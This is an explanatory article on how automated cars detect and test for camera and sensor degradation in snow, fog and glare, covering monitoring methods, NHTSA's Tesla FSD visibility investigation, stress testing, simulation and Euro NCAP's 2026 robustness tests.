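A monitor that averages the confidence scores has the same problem. Suppose a detector gives two pedestrians scores of 0.90 and 0.62 in clear air, an average of 0.76. In snow the scores fall to 0.80 and 0.41, and the software deletes the second box because its score is below the threshold of 0.5. Only the 0.80 is left, so the average rises and the monitor registers an improvement.

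Engineers can avoid this by checking whether the detector finds objects they know are there. If a car has a detailed map and its camera normally finds 95% of the mapped road signs, the chance of missing three in a row is about 1 in 8,000, provided the misses are independent. Three misses in a row would therefore be strong evidence of a problem, though the problem might only be snow stuck to the signs. The check also depends on having signs to look for, and a country road may have none for kilometres.

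Another signal is the distance between the current image and the training data. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, its internal features, and the monitor measures how unusual they are. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

Here z is the current image's features, m is their average over the training data and S describes how much they normally vary. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the current image is 2 units from the average on each. Then D² is 1² + 4², or 17. If the features follow a bell curve, only 1% of familiar images exceed 9.2, so the monitor raises an alarm. The second feature contributes 16 of the 17 because it normally varies so little.

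A network that scores the health of the whole image can do poorly in snow, as Aher's tests showed. A monitor can instead look for the obstruction itself. A patch of frost stays on the same pixels while the car moves and the scene shifts across the image, so software can look for areas that hardly change over several seconds. It has to exclude the sky and the car's own bonnet, which don't change much either.

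A car can estimate the density of fog from how contrast falls with distance. If a lane marking has a contrast of 0.30 with the road at 10 metres and 0.12 at 40 metres, the extinction coefficient is ln(0.30/0.12)/30, or about 0.03 per metre, and the visibility is about 100 metres. When snow covers the markings, the car needs something else of known contrast.

Partial obstruction is harder to detect. In Neumeister and Pape's tests, two cars with thin ice on just one sensor kept their driver assistance on and followed the car ahead too closely.

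### Five detectors and a stop sign

If several models give conflicting results for the same image, at least one of them must be wrong. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such disagreement as a warning signal. They ran five detectors (two versions of YOLO and three related to DETR) as a car approached a stop sign.

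At each distance from the sign, the researchers recorded the five confidence scores and set any score below 0.20 to zero. They then calculated the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores differ. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.40. They counted perception as adequate if the mean reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance and then stayed at or above that level. This is strict because, if one model misses the sign completely, the other four must average about 0.94.

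Most of the driving took place in CARLA, a simulator. One set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 used more extreme weather and more obstructions, including signs with altered colours and textures. The simulated car travelled at 30 mph (48 km/h) and needed 25.55 metres to stop on a dry road. The detectors did well in many scenarios. Fog and a low sun had the largest effects of any weather setting. The table shows some of the failures, including one from a real test car.

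| Scene | Stopping distance | Mean confidence at that distance | Distance at which the mean reached 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: clear day, ambulance hides part of the sign | 25.55 m | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| Simulated: rain at night, same ambulance | 25.55 m | About 0 | 12.55 m |
| Simulated: heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree in front of the sign | 25.55 m | 0.70 | About 8 m |
| Simulated: thick fog and low sun, altered sign | 25.55 m | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |
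| Real: 25 mph, person in front of the sign | 19 m | 0.00 | 13 m |

Vassilev and colleagues found that the models often disagreed widely in these simulated scenes. However, a low mean score limits how much the models can disagree. If scores between 0 and 1 have a mean of m, their standard deviation cannot exceed √(m(1 − m)). For a mean of 0.02, the limit is 0.14. In four of the five rows, the models could hardly disagree at the stopping distance because almost all of them detected nothing. They could disagree strongly only once some of them had found the sign, and by then the car was too close to stop comfortably. Strong disagreement could have warned the car in time only in the scene with the tree, where the mean was 0.70.

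In the clearest case, the real test at 25 mph, all five models failed to detect the stop sign from 39 metres away until the car reached its stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues call this a systemic failure and identify it by a low mean with a low standard deviation. They could tell it was a failure because they knew the sign was there. Five working models would also produce a low mean and a low standard deviation on a road with no stop sign.

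Disagreement between the models did reveal a different kind of failure. In a real test at 10 mph, the models' mean score stayed high from about 28 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres before recovering. Their individual scores spread widely during the drop. A monitor could have responded to that spread by keeping the earlier detection instead of letting the car release its brakes.

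All five models were trained on the same collection of everyday photographs, which made them easy to compare but probably gave them some of the same blind spots. Models with different training data or sensors might disagree earlier. Setting low scores to zero also discards faint evidence, since five scores of 0.18 become five zeros. The study covered only stop signs, included no snow, and used a simulator with weather effects that its researchers call simplified. It presents individual cases, so it doesn't show what share of failures disagreement would have caught or how many false alarms it would have caused.

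### Why unfamiliar images cannot always be recognised

The distance measure described above is an example of out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data. Such methods are limited because they learn only from familiar images.

Suppose that grey, low-contrast street scenes make up 1% of a company's training images, all taken on dull mornings when the cameras worked normally. Frost on the lens produces images that look the same. The company runs one fleet in a warm city, where frost never forms, and another in a cold city, where frost causes most of the grey images. In the warm city, the best monitor ignores grey images, because flagging them would cause false alarms in 1% of driving and detect no frost. In the cold city, the best monitor flags them. Because the training data are the same for both cities, any method that learns only from those data will produce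 the same monitor for both, and that monitor will work poorly in at least one.

More clear-weather data would not help, because it contains no information about frost. More generally, when familiar and unfamiliar conditions can produce the same images and nothing limits what the unfamiliar conditions may be, no method can guarantee a nearly optimal detector, however much familiar data it has. If engineers collect images through frosted lenses, the problem becomes ordinary classification, which is much easier, but only for the kinds of frost they collected.

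Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A street carnival may be unlike anything in the training data but still clearly visible, so a car that stopped for everything unusual would stop too often. It would also still hit some people, because the system may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk in an image that the monitor scores as ordinary.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes another approach. Instead of one answer, the model returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. A set such as "pedestrian or post" is useful to a planner, which can brake because a pedestrian is one of the possibilities. The method works as follows:

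1. Engineers choose an error rate, α, and collect n labelled examples that the model has not trained on.
2. For each example, they calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true class.
3. They sort these values and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In use, the set contains every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 999 examples and an error rate of 5%, q is the 950th smallest value. If q is 0.70, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.30. If the new example comes from the same conditions as the other 999, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than q, in which case the set contains the true class. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated.

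The guarantee depends on the new example being interchangeable with the old ones, and a snowy image is not interchangeable with clear ones. If snow pushes the probability of the true class below 0.30 in a fifth of cases, the sets contain the right answer 80% of the time instead of 95%. In general,

coverage in new conditions ≥ 1 − α − d

where coverage is the share of sets that contain the true class. The total variation distance, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. Snowy images are easy to tell apart from clear ones, and that makes d large. If a program can sort equal numbers of the two with 99% accuracy, d is at least 0.98, and the formula guarantees nothing. The real coverage may still be good, but engineers would have to measure it in snow.

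Mixing some snow into the calibration data doesn't solve this either. A 95% guarantee is an average over all encounters. If snow accounts for 1% of them, the sets could be wrong every time it snows and still average 95%. Engineers can calibrate separately for snow, which restores the guarantee for snow like that in the calibration data, but the car then has to determine which calibration applies.

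A variation gives more weight to clear-weather calibration images that resemble the snowy ones. This requires knowing how much more common each kind of image is in snow, and it assumes that images that look the same are equally likely to belong to a given class in both conditions. If the calibration data contain nothing like the current image, the method should return every possible class, which at least signals to the planner that the model can't narrow down the answer.

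*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work that applies the method to railway signals and to assisted driving in bad conditions. A set of classes is not enough for detectors, because a pedestrian the detector misses has no box and so gets no set. A related method chooses the detection threshold to keep the expected share of missed objects below a chosen level, but it makes the same assumption that conditions match.

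### The base-rate problem

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose that something dangerously obscures a car's sensors in 1 minute out of every 10,000. The monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those minutes and in 1% of the others. Over 10,000 minutes, it raises on average

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct alarms
- 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 false alarms.

Only 0.94% of the alarms are correct (0.95 out of about 101). In five and a half months, someone who drives an hour a day would get about 100 false alarms and probably one real one. By then they may well have learned to ignore the alarms. In a fleet of 500 driverless taxis that each drive 15 hours a day, the monitor would raise about 4,500 false alarms a day, so the company could not let every alarm trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre.

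For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the monitor could raise a false alarm only about once in 10,500 minutes, roughly a hundred times less often. Engineers can achieve part of that reduction by requiring the signal to persist. But a car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres during a five-second wait.

A better remedy is to take the weather into account. In a snowstorm, dangerous obscuration might occur in 1 minute out of 10, and 91% of the same monitor's alarms would then be correct (0.095 / (0.095 + 0.009)). A car can use its thermometer, wipers and a forecast to decide when to treat an alarm as serious. This works less well for low sun or a sudden cloud of dust, which can occur on a fine day without warning from the forecast.

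Designers may be tempted to soften an alert that is wrong 99 times in 100, because a loud one annoys drivers. But drivers may miss a quieter alert when it is right.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The most detailed public record of a degradation detector in use comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added a system to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough, and sent it to existing cars in a software update.

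On 28 November 2023, blinding sun glare caused several vehicles to crash on an Arizona highway. Johna Story, 71, got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around them, and a Tesla using FSD struck her at high speed and killed her. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* describes hers as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation technology. According to Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024), the crash happened in Rimrock, north of Phoenix, and the car was a 2021 Model Y.

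NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the one that killed Story, and covers about 2.4 million vehicles. At that stage, NHTSA was asking whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility in general.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, including one death and one other injury. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and defines the problem more narrowly, as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The agency also said it would examine six recent incidents that might be related.

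In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Even attentive drivers need one to three seconds to respond to a hazard, so an alert that late is of little use. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the system either did not detect that the cameras were impaired or alerted the driver too late.

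These crashes show the danger of a monitor that depends on the same cameras as the detector. Glare can hide the vehicle ahead and may also leave the monitor without evidence that something is wrong. A radar that still detected the vehicle would have provided evidence that the cameras were missing something.

Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The agency gives both dates but doesn't say that the report prompted the update. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

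We can't tell from nine crashes how often the monitor fails. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many times it warned a driver early enough, because those drives left no crash to report. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying every relevant crash.

### Tesla's answer, and "Radar Saves Us"

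Tesla's main public answer is that glare does not blind its cameras. An analyst asked about glare, fog and dust in April 2025, on a call transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. Musk replied that pictures taken towards the sun look washed out because of the processing that normally follows the sensor. He said Tesla bypasses this step and gives its network the "direct photon count", so the car can "drive pretty much straight at the sun". He thought it could see in fog about as well as people or slightly better.

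Giving a network a camera's raw readings instead of a processed image can reduce the degradation from glare, but cannot eliminate it where pixels are saturated. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla's public position is that the method does eliminate it. Raw readings commonly distinguish 4,096 or more levels of brightness, while a processed image often has only 256, so processing can discard detail that the network could use. But a saturated pixel has collected its maximum charge and gives the same reading with or without processing. Fog and a dirty windscreen reduce contrast before the light reaches the sensor, and no change in later processing can undo that.

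On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 requests. Several of them ask for the measurements needed to judge a monitor:

- how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, and then to alert the driver
- which kinds of poor visibility it cannot recognise at all
- its correct alarms, false alarms and misses, for both the older monitor ("Legacy Vision Failsafe") and a newer one ("Vision Failsafe Ranker")
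- whether Tesla changed the alarm thresholds because of photon counting
- how many miles Tesla's cars have driven each month in each driving mode.

The agency could use the counts of alarms and misses to do the base-rate calculation for a real system. The question about thresholds matters because a company that trusts its cameras more may set the alarm to go off less often. The agency also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what trade-offs Tesla had made in any changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility. Tesla's reasons for changing the alert are not public, but one may have been too many false alarms.

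NHTSA also asked Tesla for messages, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had given the agency earlier in the investigation. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to design changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* argues that the document almost certainly shows radar catching what cameras miss. Electrek openly criticizes Tesla on this subject and acknowledges that it doesn't know what the document contains. The document's title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it doesn't show whether they tested this or which radar they meant. Electrek also quotes private messages in which Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He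 added that no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision, and that ordinary radar made the system less safe.

The letter also asks Tesla to say whether 15 public statements are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has less reason to take over in a whiteout.

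Tesla says it is cooperating with NHTSA. Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the problem, according to Transport Topics. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver but later settled on undisclosed terms, so no court will rule on what the car's cameras could see.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us", according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December 2026, there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed the case or that Tesla had recalled the cars over it.

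## Can dangerous failures be found before deployment?

When a car's monitor misses frost or glare, safety depends on whether the developers found and fixed the danger before deployment. The simplest way to find dangers is to drive until they appear, but the deadliest are so rare that this takes an impractical amount of driving.

### How far a fleet would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated the distance for RAND, a US research organisation. Let R be the probability that a car drives one mile without a death. The probability of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. If Rⁿ is only 5%, a fleet with that death rate would very probably have had a death by then, so a clean record shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. For a confidence level C, the distance is

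n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This distance is ln(0.05)/ln(R), or about −3/−0.0000000109, where R is the probability of driving a mile without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it.

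This distance assumes that nobody dies. With one death, it rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injury rates take fewer miles to test because injuries are more common. For a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles come close to the first figure, but the company drove them after deployment and changed its hardware and software along the way.

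If 2% of a fleet's miles were in snow, it would have to drive about 13.75 billion miles to collect 275 million snowy ones, which would take the hundred cars about 630 years. A company can speed this up by sending cars to snowy places, as Waymo does in Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow by October 2025. If that meant 50,000 miles without an injury, it would show with 95% confidence only that the injury rate was below about 6,000 per 100 million miles, a limit 78 times the human average for all weather. Waymo therefore also tests in simulation and on closed courses, where cars can safely lose traction on ice.

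### The heavy tail of surprises

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that even a billion miles of testing might not help much. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every problem they see.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
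|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during testing | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after corrections | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

The second case has a heavy tail, meaning that very rare events are so numerous that together they make up much of the risk. Fixing a thousand problems in this case improves safety by only 1%.

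Developers can estimate which case they are in by counting repeats. The share of surprises whose kind has appeared only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. That share would be close to zero in the first case and about 99% in the second. The result depends on how developers sort surprises into kinds, since "frost on the lens" will recur more often than "frost on the lens at dusk near a school".

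In 2018, Koopman suggested a "heavy tail distribution" but marked it with a question mark. Chen, Huang and colleagues have since found, in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025), that the random variation in how people and automated cars drive follows a long-tailed distribution. This supports Koopman's suggestion for driving behaviour, but it doesn't show how many kinds of weather failure exist.

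In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that a surprise can be a new combination of ordinary things. Koopman's team tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Rain had changed what people wore as well as what the camera could see. Even when developers know about a problem, retraining may not fix it. Koopman cites a *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

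Koopman thinks developers are unlikely to solve this problem in the foreseeable future, and that driverless taxis will need remote staff to help with surprises. But the car still has to detect when it needs help, which is the same difficulty as in degradation detection.

Engineers who search for failures argue that they don't have to meet every surprise on the road, because many surprises affect the sensors in similar ways. Fog, volcanic ash and a dirty windscreen all lower contrast, so a test that lowers contrast step by step covers part of the danger from each. Simulation also lets engineers repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, calls such stress testing a necessary step because real tests of dangerous scenes are often infeasible, though it does not argue that its results transfer directly to real roads.

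Koopman argues that simulation tests only what someone has thought of. This is true of individual conditions, but a search can still find dangerous combinations of them that no engineer suspected, such as light rain and a low sun that together hide a cyclist. It can't find a problem with frost if the simulator doesn't include frost.

### Hazard analysis

The traditional way to decide what to test is hazard analysis, which engineers do largely on paper:

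1. They list what the system has to do, such as report pedestrians ahead.
2. They ask how each function could go wrong. The report might be missing, false, late or in the wrong place.
3. They look for conditions that could cause each error, such as frost on the lens.
4. They judge how likely and how harmful the result would be, then choose a countermeasure and a test.

ISO 21448 is built around this kind of reasoning. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that industry standards focus on specifically identified hazards and carry over assumptions from cars with a human driver. A human driver can often handle an unidentified hazard, but a driverless car may have no backup.

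Even a complete list of conditions leaves too many combinations to test. Vassilev and colleagues needed 972 simulated scenarios to cover six factors. Adding five more factors at three levels each, such as snow depth, lens frost, wind, street lighting and the colour of pedestrians' clothes, would raise that to 236,196.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to choose the scenarios. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes it as a search for the most likely path to a failure. Engineers first used it on a system that prevents aircraft collisions, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. The search works as follows:

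1. The simulator runs the driving software through a scene. At each moment, the search program chooses a disturbance, such as raindrops that reflect certain laser pulses.
2. The program receives a reward of log p, where p is the probability of that disturbance. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
3. If the scene ends without a failure, the program receives a large penalty.
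4. Over many runs, it learns which disturbances give the highest total.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total is the most likely one. Suppose one failure needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and another needs three with a probability of 0.3 each. The products are 0.010 and 0.027, so the program ranks the second failure higher.

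Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied the method to a lidar system. In one test, the program could delete lidar points from a car turning left. The test assigned each point a 10% chance of deletion, so each deleted point made the sequence nine times less likely. The program found that deleting 15 points at a single moment was enough to turn the car's estimated heading by almost 180 degrees, so the software predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. A more conventional attack, which deletes the points a detector relies on most, removed 112 points.

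The researchers then added simulated rain to 123 recorded scenes. They counted a failure when the software lost track of a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. In heavy rain, the search found failures in 51.2% of scenes, compared with 25.1% for random trials. In lighter rain, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. In one scene from a test of predictions alone, rain made a car driving straight ahead appear to be turning into the test car's lane, which could cause needless braking.

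These failures are not crashes. The recorded car couldn't react, and losing track of a distant vehicle may do no harm. Delecki and colleagues simulated only rain in this experiment, although their weather software can also produce snow and fog.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search also tends to find crashes no driver could avoid, such as when a pedestrian steps out two metres ahead, and to find the same kinds of crash repeatedly. They found more varied failures by building knowledge about driving into the reward.

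Lee also describes a version that looks for scenes where one system fails and another does not. A company could use it before every software update to check whether the new software misses people in snow whom the old software detected.

### From failures to a failure rate

A search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. Importance sampling can estimate this. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give each crash a smaller weight to compensate:

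crash rate ≈ (1/N) Σ h(x_i) p(x_i) / q(x_i)

N is the number of simulated trips and x_i is one of them. The value of h is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The trip's probability is p in real life and q in the simulation.

Suppose a snow squall hits 1 trip in 10,000, and the car crashes on 5% of those trips and never otherwise. The true rate is 5 crashes per million trips, so 10,000 ordinary simulated trips would probably contain none. If engineers put a squall into half of the 10,000 trips, they can expect 250 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real chance of a squall divided by the simulated chance, which is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 10,000 trips gives the true rate of 5 per million, with a typical error of about 6%. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to be as accurate.

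The estimate is accurate only if p is. If squalls actually hit 1 trip in 1,000, the estimate will be ten times too low. If the engineers never simulate freezing drizzle, it will add nothing to the estimate, even if it would kill many people. Chen and colleagues warn that current models of driving behaviour often produce unrealistic collision rates because they represent rare behaviour badly.

Kodiak, an American developer of driverless trucks, says it takes a similar approach. Its BreakPoint software searches for situations that could cause collisions, and the company feeds the results into a model of the trucks' overall risk.

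### Raising the severity until the detector fails

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, used a simpler search. They added artificial weather to a clear image, raising its severity from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%, until the detector changed an object's class or put its box in a clearly different place. They repeated this on 100 images, 60 of them from dashcams, and averaged the severities at which the detector first failed.

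On average across seven conditions, Faster R-CNN did not fail until severity reached 71.9%, compared with 43.5% for YOLOv11s, 43.0% for YOLOv5s and 39.6% for Detectron2. The table shows the results for the two YOLO models.

| Condition | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Brightness | 24.0% | 25.0% |
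| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |

Both models failed earliest in snow, and the newer one failed sooner. But the artificial snow may partly explain these results. All four detectors' confidence fell sharply between 0 and 2.5% snow, then gradually recovered as the snow got heavier. Real snow would be unlikely to have that effect, and Pettersen and Zhu attribute the drop to the program that draws the flakes.

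If a detector can fail at 5% snow and work again at 30%, its first failure doesn't mark the boundary of safe operation, and testers can't use a faster search that repeatedly halves the range. That search would need about 6 tests per image instead of up to 40.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that such thresholds could help decide when to restrict a car. Faster R-CNN, for example, first failed at an average of 70% fog. But an average is a poor safety limit because the detector fails on many images in lighter fog. If the failure points followed a bell curve with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 20 points, the detector would fail on one image in 20 before the fog reached 37%. In the study, the standard deviation for Detectron2 in fog was 25 points.

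A usable limit would also need a link to real weather, such as the visibility that corresponds to 37% fog. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that their severity scale has no such link. They also scored only the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector could miss a pedestrian and still pass because it had found a car.

A second experiment used detectors that find cones for a racing car. Training on artificial weather raised the average first-failure point from 83.9% to 89.6%. In snow, however, the first-failure point fell from 72.4% to 69.7% at best, so developers who checked only the average would have missed the drop.

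### Generated worlds

A world model can show what happens after the car reacts, which altering single images can't. It is a generative model that predicts what the sensors would record next, given the scene so far and the car's own movement. The driving software chooses an action based on the generated images, the world model generates the result, and the cycle repeats. If the car brakes late, for example, the next images show the pedestrian closer to the car.

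Waymo (2026) describes a world model that generates both camera and lidar data. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that had learned from a huge collection of videos. It can therefore produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tropical street with snow on its palm trees. (The successor to Genie 3 is already out, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*.)

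In simulation, engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, add other road users, or replay a recorded drive with the car acting differently. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video, such as one from Norway, into a simulation of what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded there.

This partly answers Koopman's objection, because the model has learned from more kinds of scenes than one company's engineers could list, but the engineers still have to ask for the right ones. Waymo's description gives no figures on how well the generated snow matches real snow, or on whether cars that fail in the generated world also fail on the road.

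### Do generated failures match real ones?

Other developers have published some comparisons between simulation and reality. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) ran a driving model on real images and on simulated versions of them. After four seconds, the two planned paths were a median of 0.15 metres apart, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compared six driving models in a generated world and in real vehicles. The results were closely correlated (0.88 and 0.84 in magnitude), but with only six models, the true correlation behind the 0.88 could plausibly be as low as 0.24.

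*Cam2Sim* (2026) shows why realistic images matter in simulation. A driving model completed all three of its real runs and all three in a simulation rebuilt from camera recordings, but failed all three in a plain simulator. Because the model never failed on the real road, the test can't show whether the rebuilt simulation would have revealed a real failure.

The more dangerous error is a generated world that leaves out a real crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam recordings of 100 real crashes. Each model was given an image taken between 2 and 0.5 seconds before the collision, along with the path of the car carrying the camera, and generated what came next. The models often generated no collision. The paper attributes this to training data in which almost every risky encounter ends safely.

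Its remedy was to train a model on videos of both routine driving and crashes, including 6,194 crash clips. The paper reports that this model predicts imminent collisions more accurately and still rarely predicts false ones in routine driving. Snow could cause the same bias if most winter videos in the training data show cars that stopped in time. A world model might then give a car more grip than it would have on real snow.

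Realistic videos aren't necessarily accurate either. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, compared Vista with a newer model, Epona. Vista's videos scored better on two standard measures of realism. But when the researchers commanded a manoeuvre, such as a left curve, Vista's video showed it only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% expected by chance.

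Vista's path stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path, on average, for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h needs about 5.7 seconds to stop on packed snow, so neither model could reliably simulate the whole stop. Both are older, openly available models. A company's own model may do much better, but outsiders would need similar measurements to know.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a generated world:

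- Level 0: its images look realistic.
- Level 1: it responds to the car's actions.
- Level 2: its developers state the conditions and length of time for which it is valid, and it rejects anything outside them.
- Level 3: testers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure.
- Level 4: results in the generated world predict real results within the stated conditions.

Only a good result at level 4 would be evidence that a car is safe. Xiaomi's comparison is evidence of that type. As with artificial snow, however, a correct ranking does not guarantee a correct failure rate.

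Matching the real failure rate would not be enough if the generated failures differed from the real ones. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which tests world models for robots, describes a robot that failed while placing its third bowl, but in the generated version it failed while picking up the first. An engineer who relied on that version would try to fix the wrong problem. *WM-Cov* (2026) adds that generated failures can be duplicates or physically unrealistic, so testers have to check each one before counting it.

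None of these comparisons reports separate results for snow. On still images, model rankings were much the same in artificial snow as in real snow, but rankings in artificial fog did not match those in real fog, so a good match in one kind of weather is weak evidence of a match in another. A direct test would be to record cars failing in real snow, generate the same scenes and count how many of the failures recur.

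### Euro NCAP's 2026 tests

Independent testers face the same choice between controlled scenes and real variety. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, used to rely on controlled track tests. A car that brakes well for a dummy on a dry, bright day may do worse at night, so the 2026 rules add "robustness layers", which vary the conditions around each standard scenario.

Some layers change how the other road user moves or how the driver behaves before the crash, and Euro NCAP generally checks these on a track. Others make perception harder with darkness, glare, roadside clutter, unusual-looking vehicles, or rain, fog, dirt and ice. For many of these, carmakers can instead submit data from driving on public roads.

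In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how the layers affect sensors. Most of them work at the testing company Applus+ IDIADA, and one works at Euro NCAP. They fitted a production-grade camera and a long-range radar to a saloon car and drove it towards car-shaped targets, using satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres as the reference.

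Darkness had by far the largest effect. The camera detected the target less often and made larger errors in estimating its distance and speed, while the radar was hardly affected. When the target was at a different angle, the camera detected it less often at 100 to 150 metres and misjudged its distance at closer range. In most tests with a car crossing from the side, neither sensor detected it early enough for the researchers to judge the effect of the layers. This result reflects the sensors' forward-facing position and limited field of view more than the conditions being tested.

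Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting their control software instead of buying better sensors. But they did not test rain, fog, dirt or ice, and they expect the layers that rely on road data to affect perception significantly. Relying on road data also raises the mileage problem again. If 2% of a carmaker's driving is in snow, a million miles of data include only 20,000 in snow, and few of those will include a person stepping into the road.

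## Are automated cars safer than people in bad weather?

Nobody yet knows whether automated cars are safer than people in snow, because the best comparisons come from cities where it hardly ever snows. In those cities, Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than people do.

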